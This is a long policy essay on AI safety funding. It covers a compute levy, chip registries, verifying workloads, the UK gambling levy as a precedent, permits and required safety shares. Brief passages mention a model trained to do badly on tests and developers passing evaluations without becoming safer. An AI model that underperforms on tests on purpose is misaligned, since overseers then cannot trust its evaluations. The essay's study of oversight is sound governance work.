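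A chip registry could help reveal unreported chip-hours. Manufacturers would report each advanced chip they sold, and owners would report where it was and when they resold or scrapped it. A company with 100,000 registered chips can use at most 219 million chip-hours in a quarter. If its levy return and its customers' bills account for only 100 million, an inspector can ask whether the chips were idle for the rest and check the answer against the electricity bill. None of these records is conclusive alone, but it is hard to falsify all of them consistently.

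Faivre and Cen point out that companies already know how to file tax returns and governments already know how to audit them, whereas a new AI inspectorate would need scarce technical staff. This favours a levy that ordinary auditors can mostly handle, with technical specialists for the chip counts.

### What an inspector can tell about the work

The UN Scientific Advisory Board considers it possible, now or soon, to verify how much compute a developer has, roughly where it is, and how it is divided between training and inference. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) examines how cloud companies could verify customers' identities, classify workloads and account for compute. Gan cites it as finding that these companies can tell whether a workload is training or inference.

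These methods work best when the customer cooperates. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that researchers have not systematically tested classifiers against customers who disguise their work, and that accuracy falls when a training run is spread over several providers. High total power use does not prove that a customer is doing AI work, because climate models, molecular simulations and financial calculations can also keep a data centre busy for long periods.

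The pattern of power use may reveal more, because thousands of chips repeat the same cycle together during training. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) models how this produces a regular rhythm at the site's power meter that ordinary inference lacks. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) measures the current flowing into the chip itself. It covers one type of Nvidia chip, and its monitor can miss some training, so a tax office could use such readings to choose whom to audit but not to calculate a bill.

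Measuring each customer request would be harder still. *Beyond Training* (2026) reviews 20 ways to oversee models in use and rates monitoring the energy and cost of individual inferences as speculative, with no product on the market.

None of these tools can distinguish safety research from capability research. Both put the same load on the chips, and some work serves both purposes. An inspector would have to read project plans and talk to researchers, who may disagree about how to classify the work.

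Gan's results suggest that the most important thing for a regulator to learn is whether safety work also advances capability. He models a regulator that sets fixed compute shares without knowing how safety research works, and measures how much worse the result can be than with full information. When freed chips can serve customers, the largest loss is 5.9 percentage points of catastrophe risk. That loss disappears if the regulator learns whether safety work also advances capability, but doesn't shrink if it learns whether safety research is unproductive.

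That information is useful for deciding how much safety research to require, but it is a poor basis for a tax bill because developers would have an incentive to relabel their research to pay less. Under a uniform charge, the label doesn't affect the bill, so researchers can answer more honestly.

### Moving abroad and untaxed rivals

In *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake*, Ostertag (2026) argues that a compute tax would drive investment abroad. The more serious version of this objection is that if only the United States charges its developers, a Chinese developer could take the lead without meeting the safety standard, and the levy would then have made the world less safe.

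How easily computing work can move depends on its type. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) rates training as very hard to relocate, because its chips must stay tightly synchronised, and inference as moderately hard, because it has to be near users. Analysis of large batches of data can move almost anywhere. This describes existing workloads, but a developer planning a new training centre can still choose the country. The UN Scientific Advisory Board also warns that developers can rent capacity elsewhere to escape checks tied to a chip's location.

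A levy at a low rate gives companies little reason to move their data centres abroad. *Moving bits instead of watts* (2026) estimates that putting data centres where conditions are best, regardless of borders, would cut construction costs by about 45 percent and energy costs by 17 to 20 percent. The estimate leaves out data security and energy security, and assumes that governments remove barriers to moving data. Companies that forgo savings of this size because of security concerns or data barriers are unlikely to move to avoid a 1 percent levy.

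The effect on the race would also be small. If a 1 percent levy led every American developer to cut its research compute by 1 percent, the equations in Gan's allocation model imply a delay of less than two days over 18 months. A 10 percent cut would cause a delay of about 18 days. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, adds that the follower progresses partly by copying the leader and has less left to copy as it catches up. Even a leader that pauses completely therefore stays ahead for longer than its initial lead suggests.

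A low rate would not prevent avoidance of the surcharge, though. At 6 percent, the surcharge costs each developer in the example $600 million a year, enough to make it worth paying for lawyers and foreign data centres to avoid it. To prevent this, the law could apply the surcharge to all the compute used by any developer that sells in the country, wherever the chips are. Foreign and domestic developers would then face the same terms, and neither would gain by moving their chips.

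This is a kind of border charge, and it would be hard to collect because a tax office in Washington cannot inspect a data centre in another country without that country's help. *Position* proposes that when an audit for its token tax fails, the government should apply a standard rate based on average use, and the same fallback could work here. Setting that rate somewhat high would give developers a reason to open their records. A simpler border charge would fall on sales to local customers, since *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* points out that a levy on value recognised at home raises the same money wherever the servers are. The EU's fee on platforms already works this way and applies to both American and Chinese companies.

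Neither kind reaches a foreign developer that sells nothing in the country. If the developer lets anyone download its model for free, local companies that run the model pay the levy on their own chip-hours, but the developer pays no levy on the compute used to train it. Foreign governments may also treat a border charge as a disguised tariff and retaliate, particularly if domestic developers can earn the credit more easily.

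Joint adoption deals with more of the problem. If the countries that host most frontier compute charge the same rate, a developer gains little by moving between them, and the countries' tax offices can compare records of chips that cross their borders. But each country would be tempted to attract data centres by collecting less than it had promised. *Agreements Have a Clock* finds that countries can sustain a pause when the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs no more than either side gains from cooperating. Monitoring a 1 percent levy should be cheaper than monitoring a pause, because the investment a country could attract by secretly undercharging its developers is a smaller temptation than the lead in AI it may gain by secretly breaking a pause.

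## Spending the revenue on public safety work

AI companies already share the cost of some safety research, but on a tiny scale. The AI Safety Fund began in October 2023 with money from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropic donors. The Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund* reports a total of more than $10 million, or a little over $3 million a year. The fund has made two rounds of grants to independent researchers, for work such as reducing threats to public security and standardising outside evaluations. It plans to spend the remaining money on narrow projects that remove urgent bottlenecks.

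The table estimates what a 1 percent levy would have raised in 2026 if developers had not changed their plans.

| Developer | Compute spending, 2026 | 1 percent levy |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (committed for the year) | $50bn | $500m |
| Anthropic (first half of the year, doubled) | $17.9bn | $179m |
| Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI | about $74bn | about $740m |
| Total | about $142bn | about $1.4bn |

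OpenAI alone would pay in little more than a week what the AI Safety Fund has collected in three years. The third row is the least certain because it relies on Epoch AI's capacity estimates for December 2025 and assumes that the other three developers spend as much per unit of computing capacity as OpenAI and Anthropic do. Without that row, the levy would still raise about $680 million, about 200 times what the fund has collected in an average year. Few organisations could grow that fast and still choose their grants well, so a government would probably have to put much of the first years' revenue into a reserve.

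### How much is safety worth?

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, tried to work out how much society should spend on AI safety. In the model that Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, sets out, people divide their income between consumption and reducing the chance that AI kills everyone. The danger comes once, after about ten years. People therefore give up some consumption now for a better chance of living out the rest of their lives. At the best level of spending,

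*s* / (1 – *s*) = η × δ × *v*.

Here *s* is the share of income spent on reducing the risk, δ is the risk, and η is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent. The variable *v* is the value of a person's remaining life, measured in years of consumption. US agencies value a life at about $10 million, or about 180 times what an average American consumes in a year. If the risk is 1 percent and η is 0.01, the right-hand side is 0.018, so people should spend about 1.8 percent of their income.

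Jones's full calculation allows for diminishing returns. In his baseline, the risk is 1 percent and money could remove at most half of it. Spending a year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. The best policy is then to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67 percent.

| Change to the baseline | Best share of GDP to spend each year |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
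| The risk is 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Money can remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP eliminates 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| A year's GDP eliminates 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% |
| The danger comes after 20 years | 10.2% |
| People also value a future population as large as today's | 29.5% |

More effective spending can lower the best share, because less money is needed to get the same result. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with values drawn at random from wide ranges. The best amount averaged 8.1 percent of GDP, but it was zero in a third of the simulations.

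The value of life is a standard figure, but nobody has measured how much risk a given sum would remove, so Jones's ranges for that are guesses. If money could remove only a tenth of the risk instead of half, the best amount to spend would fall from 15.8 percent of GDP to nothing.

These sums are also far more than any plausible compute levy would raise. With GDP of about $85,000 per person and some 340 million people, 1 percent of US GDP is roughly $290 billion, twice what the five developers together may be spending on compute. A more useful question for a levy is whether the first dollar spent brings more than a dollar's worth of benefit. Jones's approximation for the baseline implies that it brings about $3, but in the one-third of simulations where the best amount to spend is zero, it brings less than $1. His estimates are therefore a fairly good argument for having a fund, but they don't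 help set the levy's rate.

Jones thinks AI companies' decisions have such large externalities that the outcome without intervention is almost certainly inefficient. But he doesn't answer his closing question about taxing GPUs to fund safety research, and his model doesn't include competing developers or a tax.

### How public spending changes what developers do

Public safety work can also make developers more willing to adopt the standard. In the four-developer prisoner's dilemma, the last developer loses $100 million a year by adopting. If the levy pays for shared tests and tools that cut each developer's cost of compliance from $200 million to $50 million, the last developer instead gains $50 million by adopting, and the prisoner's dilemma becomes an assurance game.

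The first developer to adopt the standard would still lose $550 million, so the surcharge on developers outside it is needed at the start. Once all four have joined, the surcharge can fall to zero, whereas without the tools it would have to stay above 1 percent permanently. The tools save the four developers a combined $600 million a year. Even if the tools cost the full $400 million that a 1 percent charge raises from the four, the developers have a net gain of $200 million.

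A cut of three quarters is optimistic, because part of a standard's cost comes from delay, which free software does little to reduce. If the tools cut the cost only to $120 million, the last developer would still lose $20 million by adopting. The game would remain a prisoner's dilemma, but a permanent surcharge of just over 0.2 percent would be enough.

Other public work can weaken developers' incentive to adopt the standard. If the government pays for defences that limit the damage from an AI accident, such as faster repair of software that a model has attacked, accidents cost developers less, so each gains less by preventing them. In the assurance game, if a developer's own benefit from the standard falls from $250 million to $150 million, the last developer to adopt loses $50 million by doing so, and the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. The defences may still be worth buying, but the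 government would also need a permanent surcharge above 0.5 percent.

Developers might also rely on the fund and cut their own safety research. If a $400 million fund led each of the four developers to cut its safety work by $60 million, total safety spending would rise by only $160 million. Gan's developers responded to safer technology by speeding up, and public research could prompt the same reaction. The standard should therefore state what each developer must do itself, however much work the fund pays for, and auditors should report developers' own safety spending every year. If that spending drops soon after the fund starts, the fund is probably replacing private work.

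### What to buy

The money could go to government testing, independent assessors, open tools or basic research. The cost of testing is the easiest to estimate. In June 2026 OpenAI proposed that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, evaluate the most capable models before release. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) examines that proposal and notes that a draft House bill implies about $100 million a year for CAISI. Running the tests takes relatively little compute, so the money is mostly needed for secure facilities and for experts who could earn more at AI companies.

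Understaffing would matter a lot under OpenAI's plan, because a developer could release its model without penalty if CAISI missed the deadline. CAISI would be more likely to miss deadlines when it was busy, which would weaken the check. Khan suggests allowing CAISI a limited extension or funding it well enough to keep up.

Private assessors are the usual alternative to government testers. The US government relies on them to check the security of cloud services because there are too many services for officials to check themselves. Khan points out that this reason hardly applies to frontier AI, which has only about five developers. Government testers could start sooner, work more easily with classified information, and avoid taking fees from the companies they test. The government would still have to hire testers from those companies, so it would need conflict-of-interest rules and a waiting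 period before staff could go back. Private assessors become more useful as the number of models grows, and they may notice things that a single official team misses.

*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes a way to pay private assessors without making them depend on the companies they assess. Each large AI company would put 0.05 percent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI into a common fund. At 2025 spending levels, each company would contribute between $10 million and $50 million, similar to what large listed companies pay their auditors. The fund would choose and pay the assessors, move them to a different company after a set period, and give them a protected way to report interference.

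This deals well with the conflict of interest that sank Arthur Andersen, the auditor that overlooked fraud at the energy company Enron while earning millions from it in consulting fees. But the contributions are voluntary, so a company that disliked its assessors could stop paying. Basing contributions on capital spending also misses the chips that developers rent. A compute levy could pay for the same fund without either weakness. Five assessments at $50 million each would cost $250 million a year. After that and $100 million for CAISI, about $330 million would remain from the levy on OpenAI and Anthropic alone.

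Open tools should probably come next, because they make the standard cheaper to adopt. They might include test software, secure systems that let outsiders examine a model without copying it, and common formats for reporting incidents. The government's testers would still need to keep some tests secret.

Basic research comes last in this order only because its results are slow and uncertain. Without it, there may be nothing reliable to test. Khan notes that there is no agreed way to measure loss of control or how far AI is speeding up its own development. OpenAI's plan depends on such measurements, which take years to develop.

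### Keeping out capability research

The fund should not pay for work that mainly makes models more capable. The proposed matchmaker's screening test relies on a measurement that researchers still dispute.

A simpler check is whether a developer would pay for the project anyway because it improves a product. If so, it doesn't need public money. For other projects, the fund could start with a small grant to test the new method on an existing model, measuring both safety and general ability before and after. Suppose one method cuts dangerous failures by 30 percent and raises general ability by 1 percent, while another cuts them by 35 percent and raises ability by 10 percent. The fund would do better to expand its support for the first.

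Screening matters most for basic research into how models learn and reason, because understanding either better can help developers build stronger models. Government testing and audits carry less of this risk, although a good test of a difficult skill also gives developers a target to train for. Screening also gives influence to whoever does it. Khan warns that whoever awards grants decides which methods and assessors grow, and may quietly come to prefer approaches that suit the industry.

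### Who controls the money

The AI Safety Fund shows how easily an arm's-length arrangement can lapse. An outside organisation, the Meridian Institute, ran it at first. When Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was closing, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include the fund's main corporate donors, took over managing the grants. Nothing suggests that this has distorted the grants, but a researcher whose results embarrassed a member might reasonably worry about their next application.

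Under a compulsory levy, a developer can't punish a critic by withholding payment, but it can still lobby ministers over who runs the fund. To limit developers' influence, grant-makers could serve fixed terms that end in different years, hold no shares in AI companies, and wait before taking a job at one. Developers have knowledge that grant-makers need, so they should be able to comment on whether a project is feasible, but not vote on it or delay publication.

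A fund that receives a share of compute spending grows when developers buy more chips, so its managers have a reason to welcome those purchases. Fixing the fund's budget for several years and putting any surplus into the reserve would weaken that incentive.

Governments can divert the money too, sometimes without breaking any rule. If CAISI already received $100 million from general taxation, the government could replace that with $100 million from the levy and spend the savings on roads. All of the levy would go to AI testing, but the amount of testing would not increase. The law should therefore require existing safety budgets to continue, in addition to listing what the levy may pay for.

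### Britain's gambling levy

In April 2025 Britain replaced gambling companies' voluntary donations with a compulsory levy. Companies already had to give something each year to research, prevention or treatment of gambling harm, but the regulator could not set the amount. Some gave "as little as £1 a year", according to Drink and Drugs News' *Government confirms compulsory levy for gambling operators*. The UK government's *Government response to the consultation on the structure, distribution and governance* (2024) gives two reasons for the change: many companies were not paying their fair share, and people believed the industry had too much influence over how charities and researchers used the money.

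Online gambling operators pay a levy of 1.1 percent of their gross gambling yield, which is roughly what they keep after paying winnings. Casinos and betting shops pay 0.5 percent and bingo halls 0.2 percent. The government expected the levy to raise £90–100 million a year, but the UK government's *Statutory gambling levy* reports that it raised just under £120 million in its first year. That is about 0.7 percent of the industry's yield, which the Scottish Government's *Reducing gambling harms* puts at £16.4 billion. Compute spending is growing much faster than gambling, so revenue forecasts for an AI levy could easily be less accurate.

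Half of the money goes to treatment, 30 percent to prevention and 20 percent to research. The regulations that created the levy don't fix these shares, and the government will review them by 2030. An AI fund would need to review its priorities much sooner. The Gambling Commission, the industry's regulator, collects the levy, while health bodies, a research agency and the Scottish and Welsh governments spend most of it. The research share was £22.1 million for 2025–26. It helps to pay for a new centre run by four universities, which Innovate UK describes in *UK’s largest independent gambling harms research centre launches*.

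The gambling levy has raised money and made every sizeable company pay, but spending the money has gone less smoothly. Murray (2025) told Parliament that charities in England could use the new prevention grants from April 2026, a year after the levy began. Applicants learned the results only 13 days before the funding period started, according to SBC News' *UK charity GLEN raises concerns over switch to government-backed bodies* (2026). GLEN, a network of people who have experienced gambling harm, said that small charities might close permanently and doubted that the officials in charge knew enough about the field.

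*Short-term fund 'rapidly' set up after gambling levy raises £120m* (Civil Society, 2026) reports that the government recognised the danger of a gap and quickly set up a three-month fund for charities whose bids had failed. By November 2026 the government had provisionally allocated £39.7 million for prevention to 40 organisations (Evans, 2026, *OHID expands gambling-harm funding to £39.7 million across 40 organisations*).

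Making payment compulsory did not end the argument about industry influence either. LabourList's *The politics of the Gambling Levy money* (2026), an opinion piece, complains that officials rejected some independent charities on grounds they did not explain, while approving charities with healthy reserves from years of industry money. GamCare, a charity that had received tens of millions from the industry, was one of the two largest recipients in the first round, according to SBC News (2026). These awards are weak evidence of bias, because a charity that has run services for years will score well on experience regardless of who paid for them.

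An AI levy would have the same difficulty, since the most experienced evaluators gained much of their experience by working with developers. Excluding them would leave few people able to do the work. It would be more practical to accept evaluators who have worked with developers, but forbid new payments from developers once an evaluator accepts public money. The fund would also have to make its first grants before the evaluators' existing income stopped.

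## Comparing the levy with permits and required safety shares

Instead of charging a levy, a government could sell a fixed number of permits to use compute, or require every developer to use a set share of its compute for safety research. A levy sets a price and lets developers decide how much compute to use, while permits fix the total amount of compute and let demand set the price. A required share governs only how developers divide the compute they have.

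### Fixing the price or the amount

If a government knew exactly what compute was worth to developers, a levy and a cap could produce the same result. The economist Martin Weitzman showed in "Prices vs. Quantities" (1974) that the two go wrong in different ways when the government doesn't know this. With a levy, developers may use much more or less compute than the government intended. With a cap, the amount is certain, but staying within it may cost far more or less than the harm it prevents. Which mistake is worse depends on how steeply the harm rises as developers use more compute.

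Here is an example with invented numbers. The government expects that if the industry uses 10 million chips, the last one will be worth $10,000 a year to its user after running costs. Each further million chips lowers that value by $1,000. The 10-millionth chip also does $10,000 of harm a year, so 10 million looks like the right number. The government can either charge $10,000 a year per chip or issue 10 million permits. Every chip then turns out to be worth either $3,000 more or $3,000 less than expected, with equal probability.

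Under the levy, developers use 13 million chips in the first case and 7 million in the second. Under the cap, they use 10 million in both cases, and a permit costs $13,000 in the first and $7,000 in the second. The table shows each policy's average loss compared with the best number of chips.

| Harm done by the last chip | Levy | Cap |
|---|---|---|
| Always $10,000 | None | $4.5bn |
| Rises by $2,000 with each further million chips | $6bn | $1.5bn |

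If every chip does the same harm, the levy always leads to the right number of chips, because developers use a chip only when it is worth more than the harm it does. The cap prevents the use of 3 million worthwhile chips when demand is high and allows 3 million that do more harm than they are worth when demand is low. If the harm per chip rises steeply as more chips are used, the best number is 11 million when demand is high and 9 million when it is low. The cap is then off by 1 million and the levy by 2 million. The two policies do equally well if, with each additional million chips, the harm done by the last chip rises by $1,000 and its value falls by the same amount.

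It is hard to say which row describes frontier AI. The threshold at which risk begins in Fudenberg and Koh's model favours a cap. But in Gan's race model, extra chips have a diminishing effect on speed, so harm rises less steeply, which weakens the case for a cap. A cap also has an advantage if chips become more valuable and more dangerous at the same time, which could happen if AI suddenly became much better at AI research. Under a fixed levy, developers would then use more chips.

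This comparison matters for a levy high enough to slow development, but says little against the 1 percent charge.

### The permits in Plan A

The best-known plan for capping compute is in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario from July 2026 that the group offers as a recommendation rather than a prediction. In the scenario, the United States and China agree to regulate AI together and delay superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, until 2040. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the two countries direct all new chips to licensed customers, trace the existing ones, and move them to data centres that each side's inspectors can visit.

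Rodriguez and Cox describe a compute cap-and-trade system whose permits limit the AI economy's growth to one doubling a year. According to the blog post *ai 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast*, governments auction permits for scarce computing and robot capacity.

The proceeds pay for a citizens' dividend, because only 8 percent of Americans still have jobs by 2036–37. Astral Codex Ten puts the dividend at $25,000 per person in 2033 and $1.6 million in 2035. These sums depend on extraordinary growth, and Windfall Trust's *Brief #14* notes that critics dispute the plan's assumptions about automated research and how quickly AI spreads through the economy.

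Plan A's auctions are therefore more like a tax that shares out AI's profits than a safety levy. To stop dangerous models, the plan uses both permits and a separate ceiling on capability, which both countries raise together.

### Permits for efficiency and permits for risk

Bornstein and Bedi (2026), in *AI Cap-and-Trade*, instead want companies to use fewer calculations to serve their users, which would reduce emissions and help academics and small companies compete. Under their cap, an efficient company could sell the allowances it didn't need. They think spreading power beyond a few large companies would also make AI safer, but the cap applies to running finished models, while most of the concern about a race is over capability research.

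Many carbon markets give allowances away, which raises no money. Bornstein and Bedi describe two methods for doing this. Under "grandfathering", a company receives allowances equal to its past emissions multiplied by a factor below 1. With a factor of 0.9, a developer that had used 2 million chips would get allowances for 1.8 million. This favours the developers that were largest and gives every developer a reason to expand before the government measures its past use. Under "benchmarking", a company's allowance depends on its output and on a standard for how efficiently it should produce that output. This rewards efficiency, but the total number of allowances can grow as companies produce more.

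Bornstein and Bedi's main example of efficiency is the Chinese company DeepSeek, which was short of advanced chips because of US export rules and found ways to train and run strong models with much less compute. A developer under a cap could use similar methods to build a more capable model within its allowance, so a government using a cap to slow AI down would have to keep lowering it as methods improved.

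*What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* (Christoph, 2026) proposes permits that work more like a levy with a credit. A regulator caps the compute for high-stakes training runs, and independent evaluations determine how many permits each developer needs per unit of compute. If a careful developer needed 0.5 permits per unit and a careless one needed 1.5, the careless developer would need three times as many for the same run. Revenue from auctioning the permits could pay for auditors, evaluation facilities and other public safety work in countries that lack them.

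The multiplier also changes how much compute the cap allows. If every developer moved from 1.5 to 0.5, the same permits would cover three times as much compute. That is reasonable if the developers have really become safer, but if they have only learned to pass the evaluations, the cap loosens without any gain in safety. Christoph himself warns that developers could split up training runs to stay below the threshold.

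Permit auctions are a less dependable source of revenue than a levy. Christoph recalls that the European Union issued too many carbon permits at first and their price crashed, although emissions covered by the scheme have since fallen by about 47 percent (other climate policies probably helped). A government that set an AI cap too high would collect almost nothing from its auctions, while a 1 percent levy would still collect 1 percent of whatever it taxed.

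### Would a cap drive research into hiding?

A strict limit on compute makes hidden compute more valuable, because a cheater gains most when everyone else has slowed down. Such a limit could therefore lead to secret projects that are more dangerous than the open ones they replace. A 1 percent levy hardly creates this problem, since hiding a chip saves only 1 percent of its cost.

The AI Futures Project replies that secret projects would be too small to matter for a long time. Only a few companies design and make advanced chips, large data centres use as much power as a city, and most other chips can be traced through sales records. Astral Codex Ten reports an estimate that inspectors could find 98.5 percent of existing chips. If China used the remaining 1.5 percent for a secret project, it would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI rapidly improves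 itself. These are the planners' own estimates, and Astral Codex Ten's author wrote some of Plan A's text.

The reply is weaker for a very strict cap. If legal capability research used only a tenth of the world's compute, a secret project using 1.5 percent would have 15 percent as much compute as that research. The reply also gets weaker with time, because better chips and algorithms reduce the compute that a secret project needs. Plan A accepts this and aims to finish within a decade or two. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* adds that the plan might also cap consumer chips, or require a redesign that prevents AI training, if their production were heading for about twice its current level. Either measure could affect people who buy ordinary computers.

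A cap in one country has a simpler problem, which is that foreign rivals can openly keep going. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts China six to seven months behind the United States, and 13 to 14 months behind if it could not follow American work so closely. It concludes that limits on American compute would shrink the lead but probably not eliminate it. That would allow a temporary cap but not an indefinite one.

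### Required safety shares

The pledges and proposals for a fixed safety share differ a lot in what they measure and whether anyone could check it.

| Source | Share | When it applies | Means of checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 | 20% of the compute it had secured by then | Over four years from July 2023 | None |
| Bengio and others, 2024 | At least a third of AI research budgets | At once | None attached to the share |
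| AI Futures Project, 2026 | At least 25% of compute for safety and 70% for customers | When AI can fully automate software engineering | Auditors inside the companies; published research |
| Larsen and Dean, 2026 | At most about 15–20% for capability research | From January 2027 | Audited public reports |
| ptd, 2026 | 25% of compute, rising later | At a score of 205 on Epoch AI's capability index | The index shows when the duty begins |

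OpenAI made its promise when it set up a team to work on controlling AI much smarter than people. Both leaders left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team. One of the leaders, Jan Leike, said the team had sometimes struggled to get compute. OpenAI later said that it was keeping its promise and that the 20 percent had always been meant for safety work across the company, though the original announcement gave a different impression.

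Even if OpenAI had kept its promise, the promised share would also have shrunk as the company's compute grew. The promise covered 20 percent of the compute OpenAI had secured by mid-2023, which would be only 2 percent of its total after tenfold growth. A required share should apply to current compute. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and his co-authors avoided this problem by asking for a share of research budgets, but a company could meet a budget target by hiring safety researchers and giving them few chips.

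#### Publishing the work instead of classifying it

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposes to deter relabelling by requiring developers to publish the results and most of the code from their safety compute. A developer that used this compute for capability research would pay for the work alone but share the benefit with its rivals, so it would have little reason to cheat. Auditors could mostly check that the work was public, without deciding what counts as safety.

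If researchers must publish too much, a company may keep its newest models and code out of their experiments, making the results less useful. The AI Futures Project would exempt some material from publication, such as code that reveals a model's design. It would begin with a required safety share of about 5 percent, so low that little would be lost if companies misused all of it, and raise this to 25 percent once the rules were working. It recommends piloting a share of 5 to 20 percent now.

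A 25 percent safety share alone may do less than it seems to, since developers in Gan's race model responded to safer technology by speeding up. The AI Futures Project's proposal prevents this by also reserving at least 70 percent for customers, which leaves only 5 percent for capability research. The group assumes that safety work would advance capability as much as another 5 percent would, so the effective total is 10 percent. In Gan's model, a limit of 7.7 percent delayed the end of the takeoff period by a year, so this proposal might delay it by slightly less than a year.

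The customer minimum could be the hardest part to meet. Anthropic used at most about a third of its compute spending to serve customers in the first half of 2026, even counting free users. It would have to roughly double that share, probably by cutting prices. The AI Futures Project would also ban developers from buying AI-generated data or training on customers' data, because a customer could otherwise use a model to generate training data and sell it back to the developer.

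The group also admits that most of the extra time from a constant limit comes while AI is still fairly weak, when delay is least useful. Gan finds that extra safety compute, by contrast, helps most when it comes early. A government could therefore require a high safety share from the start and tighten the limit on capability research later.

#### Limiting capability research directly

Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, limit capability research directly. In their illustration, a company cuts capability research from 64 to 19 percent of its compute, while the share serving customers rises from 19 to 51 percent and the share for safety and other non-capability research rises from 4 to 11 percent. Work that improves both safety and capability counts as capability research. This prevents the easiest form of relabelling, which is to call such work safety research,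 although a developer could still hide a project's effect on capability.

Under the checks in Dean and Larsen's longer version, each company logs every job that runs on its chips, including who ran it and on which data. People and AI systems sort the jobs into categories, and the company publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, with descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects that it says do not advance capability. An outside auditor then verifies the report.

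Dean and Larsen concede that the basic version would not withstand companies trying to cheat, but think extra measures could limit the error to about 6 percent. If that means 6 percent of all compute, a developer with a 15 percent cap could use 21 percent, which is 40 percent more than allowed. They estimate that even without cheating, a 15 percent cap starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by only about a year, which they would use to prepare something more durable.

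#### Waiting for a capability score

ptd (2026), in *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points*, a post on the forum LessWrong, takes the 25 percent from nuclear power, where safety often accounts for 20 to 30 percent of a plant's capital cost. ECI is the Epoch Capabilities Index, and the post gives the strongest public model a score of 169.

The post assumes that danger doubles with every 5 points. It compares a 2026 hack that did $3–6 billion of damage with the Chernobyl nuclear disaster, which cost about $700 billion. Going from 169 to 205 points means just over seven doublings, which would multiply the hack's damage by about 150, to $440–880 billion, a range that includes Chernobyl's cost. ptd calls the assumption heavily simplified, and it is hard to see why a company should accept a legal duty based on it.

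A public score is at least easier to agree on than a judgment that AI has automated software engineering. But waiting for a score of 205 may be too late. ptd cites an estimate that AI scoring 210 will outperform top experts at almost everything, and calls a 25 percent share at that stage obviously insufficient but useful as a precedent. Auditors would also have to test unreleased models and check that a developer had not trained one to do badly on the tests.

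### Choosing between them

| | Levy | Tradable permits | Required safety share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect on speed | Tiny at 1%; uncertain at high rates | Limits compute, but better methods can still raise capability | Small without a limit on capability research |
| Money raised | About $1.4bn a year from five developers at 1% | Depends on the permit price; nothing if permits are free | None |
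| Information needed | Total chip-hours | Total chip-hours and a sensible cap | The purpose of each job |
| Ease of relabelling | Little to gain if all compute pays the same | Hard if all compute counts; easier if only some training does | Easy, unless developers must publish the work |
| Are the results public? | Yes, if the fund requires it | Only if auction money pays for public work | Only if the law requires it |

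A required share could direct far more resources to safety than the levy. If the five large developers raised their safety share from 5 to 25 percent, they would redirect about $28 billion of compute a year at 2026 spending levels, 20 times what a 1 percent levy would raise. The safety work would also take place at the companies that have the newest models. If developers had to publish this work, the required share would be like a levy to which they contributed research instead of money.

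But under a required safety share, companies would choose the research themselves and could avoid questions with embarrassing answers. The AI Futures Project proposes letting companies donate the compute to outside nonprofits instead, which helps only if they choose to do so. A required share also cannot pay for independent auditors or government testers, so it works better alongside a small levy than in place of one.

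Permits make the most sense if a government has good evidence that harm rises sharply above some amount of compute, and if other countries with many chips will join. They would be a poor first step for a government that only wants to fund public safety work, because it would have to choose and defend a cap before collecting any money.

A simple limit on compute is also harder for a government to abuse than one based on judgments of risk. The AI Futures Project points out that a compute rule applies to all companies equally, whereas an official could quietly skew a risk assessment to punish a company. The same concern applies to Christoph's multipliers and to a levy credit that depends on an audit.

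A government can settle these questions in stages. Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that nearly every limit on AI research needs audited reports of compute use, because a developer could otherwise do the forbidden work on unmonitored chips. A levy on chip-hours already requires a reliable total. Auditors could then learn to break that total down by purpose during a pilot of a 5 percent safety share, when mistakes would do little harm.

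In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues also favour preparing before restricting. They are not sure that the benefits of slowing AI research outweigh the drawbacks. If slowing it becomes necessary, they would define when automated research poses severe risks and then give companies incentives to move resources away from the riskiest work. They do not specify a levy, but a surcharge on capability research above that threshold would be one such incentive, if auditors had learned to identify such research by then.
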